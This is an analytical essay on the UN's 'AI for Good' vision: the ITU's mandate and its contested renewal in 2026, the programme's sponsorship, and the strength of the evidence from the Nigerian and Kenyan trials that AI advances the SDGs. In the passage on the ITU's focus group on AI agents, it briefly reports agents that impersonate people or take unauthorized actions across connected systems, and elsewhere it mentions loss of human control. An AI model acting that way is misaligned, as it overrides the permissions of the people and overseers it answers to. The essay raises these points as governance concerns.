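# AI for sustainable development as a vision of international organizations

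## What does it mean to call "AI for Good" an imaginary?

AI for Good is a United Nations programme that looks for uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in health, farming, disaster response and other public purposes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technologies, started it in 2017 and holds an AI for Good summit in Geneva every year. Its stated aim is to help countries reach the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which UN member states adopted in 2015 as goals for 2030. UNESCO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the World Bank promote much the same hope. The ITU's web page on AI begins: "Artificial intelligence can turbocharge sustainable development and bridge digital divides – or widen them." António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had already used the verb "turbocharge" at the time of the 2024 summit, according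 to IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN meetings.

That sentence assumes that development is already heading the right way and that AI will speed it up. The only risk it includes is that some countries will gain this advantage and others will not. AI is the only grammatical agent in the sentence. People first appear in the next one, which puts the ITU at the front of a collective effort to "harness AI for humanity". The rest of the page mentions governments, more than 47 UN partners and 40,000 young people in a robotics contest. Business leaders appear as survey respondents, and the technology industry as a source of emissions. No one is described as deciding which AI systems to build, or whether to build them.

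The sentence also doesn't specify how much faster, for which goals, by what date, or compared with what else the same money could buy. The ITU does list incompatible regulations, a shortage of skilled people, misinformation, job losses, and energy use as dangers, but none of these is a catastrophe. It also names a prerequisite, connecting the third of the world's population that is still offline, which is work the ITU has championed since the 1980s.

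### The goals, and how late they are

The 17 goals range from ending extreme poverty to protecting the oceans, and include 169 targets. They are political commitments and do not legally bind governments. *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2019) examines where AI might help or hinder progress across all 169 targets.

Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals is poor. According to the United Nations' *Key Messages: The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), of the 139 targets with enough data to measure a trend, 36 per cent are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are moving too slowly, and 15 per cent have regressed from 2015. Even targets making moderate progress may be missed. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN-backed research network, expects the world to meet only 16 per cent of targets by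 the deadline, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

Funding is also getting scarcer. Official aid fell by a record 23 per cent in 2025, and the UN puts the yearly gap in finance for the goals at $4 trillion. The UN's remedies include "harnessing digital technologies, including AI". Institutions that are behind schedule and short of funds have the most reason to want a technology that promises speed. This helps to explain the appeal of "AI for Good", but it isn't evidence of whether AI delivers.

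### An idea made for nations

Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, publicly performed picture of a desirable future that people expect a technology to bring about and that institutions uphold. Calling "AI for Good" an imaginary does not imply that the future it describes is unreal or its promise false. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, the plan for the research from which the concept grew, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling wrote that imaginaries both describe futures that people could attain and prescribe futures that people ought to attain. They argued that imaginaries can therefore steer public spending and the design of technology, and can justify who gets the benefits.

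Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea of an imaginary in *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, and it emphasized containment. In South Korea the phrase was "atoms for development". The difference also appeared in law. South Korea's 1972 constitution added an article on promoting science and technology to benefit the national economy. In 1975 its cap on liability for a nuclear accident was about $6.2 million, and even after later increases the cap was far below the American total of $10 billion. South Korea was much poorer, so the cap alone is weak evidence of a different vision. Jasanoff and Kim base their argument on a wider pattern, including how differently the two countries responded to the accidents at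 Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

The pair has a close counterpart in the UN's debate on AI. In *People, Power, and AI*, Melamed and Ladd (2026), of the UN Foundation and the UN Economic Commission for Europe, find that two narratives dominate that debate. One holds that AI is so dangerous that somebody must carefully control frontier work. The other gives priority to the lack of skills and infrastructure that holds back the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The two narratives compete for time in the same meetings, whereas in the nuclear case each picture belonged to a different country.

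Jasanoff's later definition, in *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which she edited with Kim, describes imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". In the rest of the definition, advances in science and technology make the desired social order possible, and that order supports further advances. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, notes that this version also stopped limiting imaginaries to nation-states, so corporations, social movements and professional societies could have them too.

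Research on imaginaries later extended to international organizations. *Anticipatory Global Governance* (2022) introduces a set of studies on how these organizations imagine futures and try to establish them in the present, across many fields. The concept fits them less easily than it fits states. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, associates imaginaries with "active exercises of state power" and the management of dissent, but a UN agency has no police, taxes or parliament. Any effects its imaginary has must come through advice, money, standards and repetition.

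### Does AI for Good qualify?

AI for Good clearly meets the institutional criterion for an imaginary. Its *About us* page traces the programme's mandate to a 2022 resolution of the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, the agency's highest body, and to 2024 resolutions of its standards assembly and the UN General Assembly. With a permanent staff and more than 50 partner agencies, the programme would survive a change of leadership.

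The public performance of this vision is just as easy to document. A humanoid robot called Sophia spoke at the first summit. The ITU, which organizes the summit, counted over 12,000 participants from 177 countries at the summit and a sister forum in July 2026 (*Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity*, 2026).

It is harder to settle whether the vision is collectively held, though several organizations certainly share it. Calvo (2023), in *An opportunity or a concern*, reports Marie Francisco and Björn-Ola Linnér's finding that the UN, the European Union and the World Economic Forum all treat AI as both a tool for sustainability and something to govern. Albuquerque, Siqueira and Santos (2025), in *Digital technologies and partnerships for Sustainable Development Goals*, coded 145 excerpts from six UN documents of 2022 to 2024 and found digital technology repeatedly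 described as accelerating the goals, with unequal access as the main obstacle. However, they chose documents that link technology to the SDGs, so some of that agreement comes from the selection. Even dissenters within the UN system tend to accept the vision and dispute how to achieve it. Marwala (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Save the SDGs on Its Own*, published by the United Nations University, argues that AI will speed up progress only where governments build institutions able to guide it.

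All this evidence concerns officials and their texts. Scholars distinguish imaginaries from "vanguard visions", which are futures that a small elite promotes but a wider public has not taken up. A vanguard vision may never become an imaginary. Hendriks and colleagues cite research on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air in Sweden, where a vision won over technical experts and some policymakers but few people outside those groups took it up. AI for Good is an imaginary of international organizations, but whether the governments and people it addresses share it depends on what happens in their countries.

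An imaginary resembles a slogan, a policy and a forecast, but differs from each. "AI for Good" is also a slogan, but the ITU could drop the words and keep the mandate, the summit and the picture of the future. A policy names a measure and who is responsible for it, while the Harvard programme describes imaginaries as less explicit and less politically accountable than policy agendas. A forecast gives a date or a probability, so events can prove it wrong. The "can turbocharge" claim gives neither, so missing most of the goals in 2030 would not disprove it.

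### Four organizations and their powers

The ITU was founded in 1865 and has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities. It has hard power over radio, where it coordinates the use of spectrum and satellite orbits, and its Radio Regulations are a treaty. It has no comparable power over AI. It has published more than 180 AI standards, which are voluntary for companies and governments.

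UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its member states can adopt conventions, which bind the countries that ratify them, and recommendations, which carry only moral weight. UNESCO's main text on AI, the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, is therefore not legally binding.

UNDP works in about 170 countries and territories and relies on voluntary contributions. Its staff advise ministries and run projects with the government's consent, often for many years, but it makes no rules.

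*The World Bank* lends and gives money to the governments of poorer countries. It is formally part of the UN system but answers to its shareholders, the member states. Their votes depend largely on the capital they contribute, so rich countries have the most say. The Bank can attach conditions to its loans, which gives it an influence over governments that the others mostly lack.

None of the four can order a government to write an AI strategy, or a company to stop training a model.

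### Two claims about influence

One claim is that the vision shapes national AI strategies in the Global South. This claim matters because of the AI divide, the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and the ability to build or govern AI. Melamed and Ladd also include language representation and influence over standards in the divide, and warn that late adopters may miss the benefits of AI but still suffer its harms. A government that lacks these resources has reasons to accept outside help with its strategy, and that help may come with a particular vision of the future.

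Shared phrases are the easiest evidence that an international agency's vision influenced a national strategy, but also the weakest, since governments and agencies may both have taken them from elsewhere. Stronger evidence would be a strategy that changed in the direction of an agency's advice after its advisers arrived, especially if a new office or budget line followed. The best evidence would be a comparison with similar countries that had no such advice. The claim would be weaker if governments had the same plans beforehand, if the SDGs appeared in the foreword while the money went to other aims, or if the ideas came more directly from companies or foreign governments. Adaptation complicates the test, because a strategy can owe a lot to a vision and look little like it. In a case that Hendriks and colleagues describe, the United Kingdom, Portugal and Singapore each imported the innovation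 model of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The United Kingdom made it a local cluster around Cambridge, Portugal made it a national network, and Singapore made it part of a strategy of global alliances.

The other claim is that the vision sidelines catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale through misuse, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, or through loss of human control. Existential risk, the danger to humanity as a whole, is the most extreme form. Not every mention of safety concerns catastrophic risk. For example, the ITU (2026) writes that autonomous systems raise questions of accountability and human oversight, which relates to control but does not suggest harm on a very large scale.

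A subject is sidelined when somebody has raised it but it gets no place, or only a minor one, in agendas, agreed texts or budgets. If nobody asked a body to discuss catastrophic risk, its silence is a different failing. Showing that the development vision caused the sidelining requires separate evidence. Successive drafts of a UN text would be strong evidence if a passage on catastrophic risk disappeared while delegates argued that development must come first. Agreed texts that treat both subjects seriously would count against the claim, as would governments that champion both. An omission with another source, such as a great power's veto or a mandate that excludes military matters, could not be attributed to the development vision.

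The early evidence is mixed. Melamed and Ladd explicitly exclude biological weapons, cyberattacks and existential danger from their paper on AI and development, though they consider the existential narrative well represented in current debates. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Much of the attention went to whether AI development should slow down. Brazil and Spain urged restraint, while President Trump promised to encourage speed. But governments can want restraint for many reasons besides fear of catastrophe, and their speeches don't commit them to wording in an agreed text or to funding.

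## How did a telecommunications agency come to lead the UN's AI vision?

AI for Good began as a conference and received a formal mandate five years later. The ITU held the first summit in Geneva in June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American charity that offers large cash prizes to teams that solve a technical problem. According to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024), the purpose was already to build a platform for AI tools that support the SDGs.

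The pandemic forced the summit online in 2020, and staff replaced the annual event with webinars and meetings that ran all year. In 2022 they added the Neural Network, a website where members watch talks and look for partners. The summit later returned to Geneva, but the online programme continued beside it. In *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July*, the ITU (2026) counted that year's summit as the seventh, although the programme was in its tenth year.

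### A mandate tied to telecommunications

The ITU's member states meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference. At the 2022 conference in Bucharest, they adopted Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). They told the Secretary-General to concentrate on networks good enough to support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient, while keeping the ITU's work "within its mandate and core competencies".

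In the resolution, governments noted that the ITU had already set up the AI for Good platform with more than 40 other UN agencies. One of their six instructions to the Secretary-General was to keep working with those agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, "such as through the AI for Good platform". That instruction is the main basis for the programme's work on farming, health and schools. The resolution does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "governance". The closest it comes is a mention of the "opportunities and challenges" of AI related to telecommunications.

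North American and European governments supplied the drafts of the ITU's AI resolution. *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a post by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski on the internet infrastructure website CircleID, describes the final text as a merger of a US-Canadian proposal and a European one. Canada and the United States' *Draft new resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022) already paired AI with telecommunications in its title. At the ITU's standardization assembly in New Delhi two years later, Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) proposed standards work on AI "in support of telecommunications". The assembly adopted Resolution 101, on AI, and the ITU's development conference adopted another AI resolution in Baku in 2025.

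The programme's staff interpret these texts generously. On its website, AI for Good presents Resolution 101 as confirming its role in setting standards for trusted AI and training member states, and calls its programme "ambitious". That reading is defensible, since governments have repeatedly endorsed the platform and none of the resolutions closed it down, although the governments that drafted the mandate focused it on networks.

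### The attempt to narrow it in 2026

The next Plenipotentiary met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, with six proposals to amend Resolution 214 to consider. Rutkowski regarded five as modest. These five came from the African, European and Arab regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

The sixth came from the United States, which had helped to write the original. According to Rutkowski, the US wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, delete references to shared concerns, and forbid the ITU to do any work in support of AI governance, regulation or ethics. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, and it raises the strongest fears about loss of human control. The US proposal would have added the term to the resolution while barring the ITU from most of the work it could do in response. Rutkowski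 was arguing against the proposal, so his summary is not neutral.

The US objected to the agency's remit rather than its leadership. Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026) reported that in a February speech, a senior US official opposed any ITU role in regulating the internet but backed the re-election of its Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. She won 164 of 173 votes in Doha, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

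*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that governments in Doha agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support AI standards that make networks more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build AI skills. It is harder to establish what happened to the American ban. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, but that only authorized users can open the provisional text. The published priorities for AI omit governance and ethics, but so did the 2022 resolution, so the omission doesn't show that the United States prevailed.

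The episode is relevant to the claim that the development vision sidelines catastrophic risk. If the ITU says little about catastrophe, it may be because its staff and members prefer to talk about development. It may also be because its mandate covers networks and a powerful member has tried to stop it from working on AI governance at all. This second explanation could hold even without a shared vision, or "imaginary", of AI as a tool for development.

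### What the programme does all year

In 2025 Bogdan-Martin ordered a review of all the ITU's AI activities to consider whether to expand, keep or end each one. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which she submitted to the agency's Council, records more than 100 activities, with over 40 staff helping to run them.

Many of the activities are contests. Start-ups compete in the Innovation Factory. In 2024, four finalists each had four minutes on stage, and the judges chose Stemuli, an American company that teaches through AI-generated games. Students and engineers enter machine-learning challenges, some of them on communication networks, and school teams build robots for disaster response. Webinars also run almost every day.

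The Neural Network had 35,000 users in 2024 and more than 55,000 members by March 2026. The programme's website gives a different figure of 37,000 "active contributors". None of these figures measure how many connections made there lead to a working project.

Training has become a second line of work for the ITU. The AI Skills Coalition, a partnership that offers free courses, set out to train 10,000 people in 2025. In a separate course on AI governance, officials draft a five-year governance plan for their own country. The course was first held in Geneva that October, with participants from 33 countries. Japan paid for workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia that trained 253 people from 16 states. The ITU reports these numbers as outputs, and they don't measure what the participants did afterwards.

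Standards are the part of the programme closest to the agency's traditional business. The report to the Council gives a total of over 470 AI standards and related publications, but this includes unfinished work and documents that are not standards. The ITU has published about 180 AI standards. Much of the work is about networks, such as automating 5G, monitoring the radio spectrum and predicting call quality. Other groups study the environmental impact of AI systems and security threats to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf.

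At the July 2026 summit, the ITU set up a focus group on AI agents, a forum open to any interested expert that does preparatory work for later standards. *ITU launches global standards initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (ITU, 2026) describes the problem as agents that impersonate people or organizations, or that take unauthorized actions across connected systems. The group is to produce common definitions, ways for agents to prove their identity, and benchmarks for testing agents continuously. The ITU planned two early meetings, in Paris in November 2026 and in Geneva in January 2027.

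The ITU's programme comes closest to addressing human control in its planned frameworks for AI agents. The ITU wants people to keep meaningful control when agents carry out financial transactions or operate critical infrastructure such as power grids, where a failure could do harm on a large scale. But the frameworks deal with identifying and checking agents once they are in use. They don't address whether a developer should build a more dangerous model, and companies will be free to ignore any resulting standard.

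### Attendance, and a change in what the ITU counts

The published attendance figures suggest that the summit more than doubled in a year.

| Year | Participants | Countries | Events included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over 5,000 | 147 | AI for Good summit |
| 2025 | over 11,000 | 169 | AI for Good summit and WSIS+20 High-Level Event |
| 2026 | over 12,000 | 177 | AI for Good summit and WSIS Forum |

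The last column explains at least part of the jump. WSIS is the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that is much older than AI for Good and holds its own yearly forum. *ITU's AI for Good Global Summit energizes collaboration on AI governance, skills, and standards* (ITU, 2025) gives combined figures for the two events, and the 2026 figures are also combined, so it is impossible to tell from them how many people came for AI.

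The totals for 2025 and 2026 can be compared, and they show growth of roughly a tenth. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) also reported a record number of visitors, despite a new participation fee from which governments, UN agencies, charities and anyone under 18 were exempt. The range of countries is perhaps more informative than the headcount. Ministers from 100 countries attended the 2025 events, and more than half of them represented developing countries.

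### Who pays

The ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) lists, by donor, the cash the agency received from outside its regular budget. The entries for the 2025 AI for Good summit, including a sponsored workshop and a lunch, total about 2.8 million Swiss francs (CHF), more than half of all the sponsorship the agency received that year.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose government co-convenes the summit, gave the most, CHF 260,000. The law firm DLA Piper gave CHF 250,000. China Telecom and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, each gave CHF 187,500, and Microsoft gave CHF 180,000. Governments directly supplied only about 13 per cent of the total, though several of the Chinese sponsors are state-owned. Sponsors that the ITU lists under China gave about CHF 820,000 and those under the United States about CHF 740,000,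 so neither of these rivals in AI dominates the summit's income.

By March 2026, the list for that year's summit had Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi institute in the top tier, the South Korean and Japanese ministries responsible for communications in the next, and Google, Lenovo and TikTok lower down. It no longer included China's three big state operators, which had together paid more than CHF 540,000 the year before.

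Google made the largest corporate gift for AI work in 2025, paying CHF 786,136 for AI and robotics teaching under the Skills Coalition. The ITU plans school clubs in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire for pupils aged 10 to 18.

The evidence shows that sponsors are paying to be seen supporting AI for Good, but not that they decide what the summit discusses. A partnerships manager for AI for Good, in her profile on the programme's website, invites companies that "would like to be seen supporting the leading UN platform" to ask about sponsorship. The consultancy Deloitte gave CHF 130,000 to the 2025 summit, and it also worked with the ITU on the 2024 summit report and the programme's 2025 *Impact Report*. Its sponsorship is relevant to how much weight those reports carry as evidence of success.

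Member states' own money plays a smaller part than the agency would like. The ITU set up an AI Fund in 2025, and in April 2026 the Secretary-General asked the Council to add CHF 1 million to it from the previous year's savings (*Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation*, 2026). That is about 0.6 per cent of a yearly budget of CHF 164.3 million. AI is still a modest part of the ITU's spending, though it is prominent in the agency's publicity. In the same paper, the Secretary-General asked for CHF 500,000 to hire staff for the ITU's treaty work on satellite filings, which states and operators submit so that their satellites don't interfere with one another. Processing these filings was taking about 14 months, and the ITU aimed to reduce that to four.

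### The future on stage

The summit makes its vision of the future easier to believe by showing people parts of it. In 2024 the French company Wandercraft showed an exoskeleton, a motorized frame worn on the body, that had let the paralympic tennis player Charlotte Fairbank walk for the first time in 16 years. Luís Oliveira, who has an illness that paralyses nearly every muscle, talked with the audience through a headband that reads electrical signals from the body. Software from OpenAI had recreated his voice. An entrepreneur sent French president Emmanuel Macron a message on social media without using his hands, and Macron answered.

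These achievements matter a great deal to the people involved, but they are thin evidence about development. A demonstration shows that a device can work once, with its makers present. It doesn't show the price, the failure rate, who does the repairs, or whether a health ministry in a poor country could afford it. The 2024 summit report treats a headset that guides blind people with vibrations as an answer to a global need. In a few lines, it puts the number of visually impaired people worldwide at more than 330 million, notes that guide dogs cannot meet such a need, and presents the headset, which was not yet on sale.

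Artists and film-makers also take part. The plans for 2026 included a film festival, an AI art competition, robots, brain-computer interfaces, and the premiere of a documentary series about AI and humanity's most urgent problems, with Leonardo DiCaprio as executive producer. Political leaders took part when the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Rwanda's president Paul Kagame and Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff, met for the first time.

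Speakers also warn about AI's risks, but these warnings get less time. The day before the 2024 summit, the ITU held a Governance Day that included a panel on AI safety and risk. The campaigner Tristan Harris told the summit that people had to "see the risk clearly" to choose their future. The official report quoted him but didn't address the most serious dangers. Its list of challenges contains 18 questions on matters such as bias, privacy, surveillance, energy use and dependence on foreign technology. None concerns loss of human control, and only the phrase "other harmful purposes" could cover an AI-assisted attack. The report also calls for governance to be "an enabler rather than an inhibitor of technological progress", which leaves little room for the possibility that some systems should not exist.

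There are signs of change. An academic advisory group to the ITU is preparing a report that will cover artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work that people can. In 2025 the ITU and 53 UN partners held a governance dialogue during the summit, and in 2026 the UN held its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the same site and in the same week as that year's summit.

### Ambition and aptitude

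The ITU has an obvious interest in leading on AI, because money and political attention have moved there while its traditional subjects are telephone networks and the radio spectrum. Other bodies were already working on AI, and Resolution 214 acknowledges the work of UNESCO, the OECD and a joint technical committee of two other standards organizations, ISO and IEC. The ITU's officials are fairly open about what they hope to gain. They justified the extra CHF 1 million as a way to "reinforce ITU's leadership in AI and innovation", and they told the Council that AI for Good creates "viral moments" that raise the ITU's visibility and credibility within the UN system. Critics have long suspected the agency of wanting a wider remit. Before Doha, the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed proposals to extend the ITU's work into internet architecture and identifiers,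 which other institutions already handle.

The agency explains its role first by its long-standing work to connect people who are offline. Nearly every government is a member, so countries that don't belong to smaller groups can take part in its standards work and summits. As evidence of demand, it can also cite its early 2024 survey, in which 85 per cent of member states had no AI regulations or policies.

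The ITU also chairs, with UNESCO, the working group through which more than 60 UN bodies coordinate their work on AI. It compiles the yearly catalogue of the UN's AI projects, which grew from 406 entries in 2024 to 729 in 2025. It belongs to the joint secretariat that supports both the Dialogue and the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The ITU leads the UN's AI work in the sense that these tasks put it at the centre of that work, though they give it no authority over other agencies.

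How well the ITU is suited to using AI for development depends on the project. Its Early Warning Connectivity Map uses AI to find places where a mobile alert about a flood or storm would reach nobody, with results for 33 countries so far. The ITU is well suited to this project because few organizations know more about network coverage. In Lesotho, it is helping to build an AI advisory service for small farmers with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which contributed CHF 61,500 in 2025 and has the farming knowledge that the ITU lacks.

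## How strong is the evidence that AI advances the Sustainable Development Goals?

*The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* found that AI could help the world reach 134 of the 169 targets, a figure that is often repeated, and could hinder 59. Ricardo Vinuesa and nine other academics published the paper in *Nature Communications* in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared.

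The ten authors acted as their own panel of experts. They divided the 17 goals among themselves and searched the literature on each target for published evidence that AI could help or hinder it. They accepted studies of real applications, laboratory work, reports by bodies such as UN agencies, and documented commercial products, but not press coverage or educated guesses. Another colleague then reviewed the analysis of each goal, and the group discussed each link until they agreed. One published study was enough to establish a link, although nearly all the targets had several.

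A method like this depends on judgement, and the totals changed after the May 2019 preprint, which gave 128 and 58. The paper also defines AI broadly, as any software that can perceive, decide, predict, find patterns, converse or reason. Its evidence on energy includes the electricity used by Bitcoin, which has little to do with AI.

### Adding up the targets

The two totals are 79 per cent and 35 per cent of the 169 targets. Together they make 193 entries, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists. The ITU's *AI for Good Impact Report* (2024) reprints the percentages for each goal, which allow a closer estimate. Goal 4, on education, has ten targets. AI could help with all ten and hinder seven, so those seven are on both lists. The same calculation across all the goals gives an overlap of at least 42 targets, a quarter of the 169. AI could therefore also help with most of the targets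 it could hinder.

A count of targets does not measure how large an effect is, how likely it is or what it costs. For example, Vinuesa and colleagues put Target 1.1, on ending extreme poverty, on the positive list because AI can find poor areas in satellite images, and on the negative list because AI may raise the qualifications that jobs require. But a map of poor areas can raise incomes only if a government or charity spends money there. A cure for malaria and a slightly better rainfall forecast would each add one target to the positive list, so subtracting the 59 negative targets from the 134 positive ones would not measure the net benefit.

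Vinuesa and colleagues made some allowance for the quality of the evidence by weighting the studies. Studies that used data and sophisticated tools on the exact question and could apply more widely got a weight of 1, data-based studies that were harder to generalize got 0.75, anecdotal work got 0.5, and theory or speculation got 0.25. For each target, only the strongest study in each direction counted. With these weights, the positive share fell from 79 to 71 per cent and the negative share from 35 to 23 per cent. The evidence of harm was thus weaker than the evidence of benefit, especially for the environmental goals, but this doesn't mean the harm itself is smaller. The paper notes that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news, and that it may take longer studies to discover harms.

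The authors acknowledged other gaps. Many of the encouraging studies took place in laboratories, with small datasets or prototypes. The search found only a handful of examples from countries without strong AI research, the countries that the development vision is mainly about. The authors, whose figure supporters of AI for development like to use, also called for more research on AI safety and on the catastrophes that a systemic fault in AI could cause.

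### How the ITU presents impact

The ITU has published two impact reports with Deloitte, a sponsor of its summit. The 2024 edition offers thin support for the claim in its executive summary that AI is "already enabling effective progress" on every goal. For each goal, a box headed "Impact" gives the 2020 percentages, without the weighting, and three examples of AI use, each about a line long. None of the 51 examples includes a measured result, a comparison group or a cost. A few are not uses of AI, such as the first example for goal 17, on partnerships, which is to align AI development with the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some of the links lead to journal articles, but others lead to the websites of companies such as IBM, SAP and PwC, and the one on oil spills points to Deloitte's internal file-sharing system.

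The text around the boxes is more careful, describing risks for each goal and setting optimistic forecasts beside sceptical ones. On economic growth, for example, the ITU and Deloitte cite one estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and another, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that it would raise GDP by about 1 per cent over ten years.

The second edition of ITU's *AI for Good Impact Report* (2026) drops the goal-by-goal format and describes nine projects in more detail, giving the problem, solution and impact for each.

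| Project | Place | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Giga, which maps and connects schools | Worldwide | 2.2 million schools mapped; better access for over 11 million students |
| Software that reads stroke scans | England | Time to treatment cut from 140 to 79 minutes; recovery with little or no disability up from 16% to 48% in pilots |
| C2itech, drug testing on 3D tissue models | Not specified | Projections only |
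| MamaMate, a talking device for new mothers | Africa | A prize and plans to expand; no figures on mothers' health |
| Climate-risk simulator | Dominican Republic | Still in development |
| Route planning for waste collection | An unnamed Indian municipality | Over 20% saved on fuel costs; 36 tonnes less CO₂ a year |
| Traffic cameras | Raleigh, United States | More than 100 cameras installed |
| DeepINDRA, flood forecasting | India | Better warnings and coordination; no figures |
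| LEAP Navigator, advice on livestock | Mainly emerging economies | Support for a range of producers; no figures |

Only the English and Indian projects report a measured change in a service or its results. Giga reports how many people it has reached. None of the nine descriptions mentions a comparison group or the system's cost, and none covers a failed project.

The stroke figures are impressive, but they come from a rich country with specialist centres and brain scanners. The description attributes the whole improvement to AI, but it is impossible to tell how much came from other changes in stroke care without a comparison group. In Raleigh the problem was congestion, but the reported result is a number of cameras, with no figure for journey times.

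The choice of cases also favours projects connected to the organizers. Deloitte India built the waste-collection system, the ITU runs Giga with UNICEF, and MamaMate won AI for Good's start-up contest. Officials may find a catalogue of promising projects useful for seeing what others are trying, but it can't show how often such projects succeed, because it includes only those that somebody chose to display.

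### A chatbot after school

Field trials can answer questions that a catalogue leaves open, because they compare people who had a tool with similar people who didn't. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial by the World Bank's education department in Edo State, Nigeria. The researchers randomly assigned some public secondary school students to a six-week after-school programme in which they practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria* (Vota, 2025) gives the number of students as 800 and the date as mid-2024.

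Students in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, according to *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. An effect of that size would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. But students who use a chatbot for six weeks will naturally learn something about AI. The effect on English alone, the main outcome, was 0.23 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 59th percentile.

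That is a worthwhile gain for six weeks of work, but it is far smaller than the effect the second impact report mentions when it introduces AI tutors. The ITU and Deloitte write there that students with individual tutoring outperform 98 per cent of those in ordinary classes, which would be an effect of about two standard deviations. That figure concerns tutoring in general, and the Nigerian trial suggests that readers shouldn't expect an effect that large from a chatbot.

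The trial can't settle how much of the gain came from the chatbot. As the World Bank describes it, the programme took place after school, so the students also got extra hours of study. A comparison group that spent the same extra hours with an ordinary textbook would have helped to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the added study time. A six-week programme in one state also can't show whether the gain lasts, or whether schools without computers or reliable electricity could repeat it. De Simone and colleagues write that such tutoring can have "transformative impacts" in poor settings if people design and use it properly. For now, the evidence supports the more modest claim that a seemingly inexpensive supplement helped several hundred teenagers with their English.

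### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

More detailed evidence from health care shows that an AI tool can improve clinicians' work without measurably benefiting patients. Penda Health, a social enterprise founded in Nairobi in 2012, runs clinics where clinical officers with three-year diplomas treat patients. These officers often have no senior colleague to ask, because sub-Saharan Africa has only about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in OECD countries.

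*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda first tried software with fixed decision trees, which gave reminders about common conditions but couldn't handle the variety of cases that officers see in a day. Penda's later tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check an officer's notes during the visit and raises a red alert if something looks wrong or dangerous.

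OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, published the first large study with Penda in July 2025. It covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16 per cent and treatment errors by 13 per cent. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI was helping to assess its own product, and fewer errors don't always lead to better health for patients.

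A more independent trial tested that directly. PATH, a Seattle global health charity, launched it with a plan to recruit 9,000 patients, according to GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*. Researchers from the Kenya Medical Research Institute's programme with the Wellcome Trust and from the University of Birmingham took part, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research supported the Birmingham team. Three of the 15 authors work for Penda.

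*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with the AI (52 officers) or without it (51). The researchers randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who had seen the AI's advice for one patient would still remember it when treating the next. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

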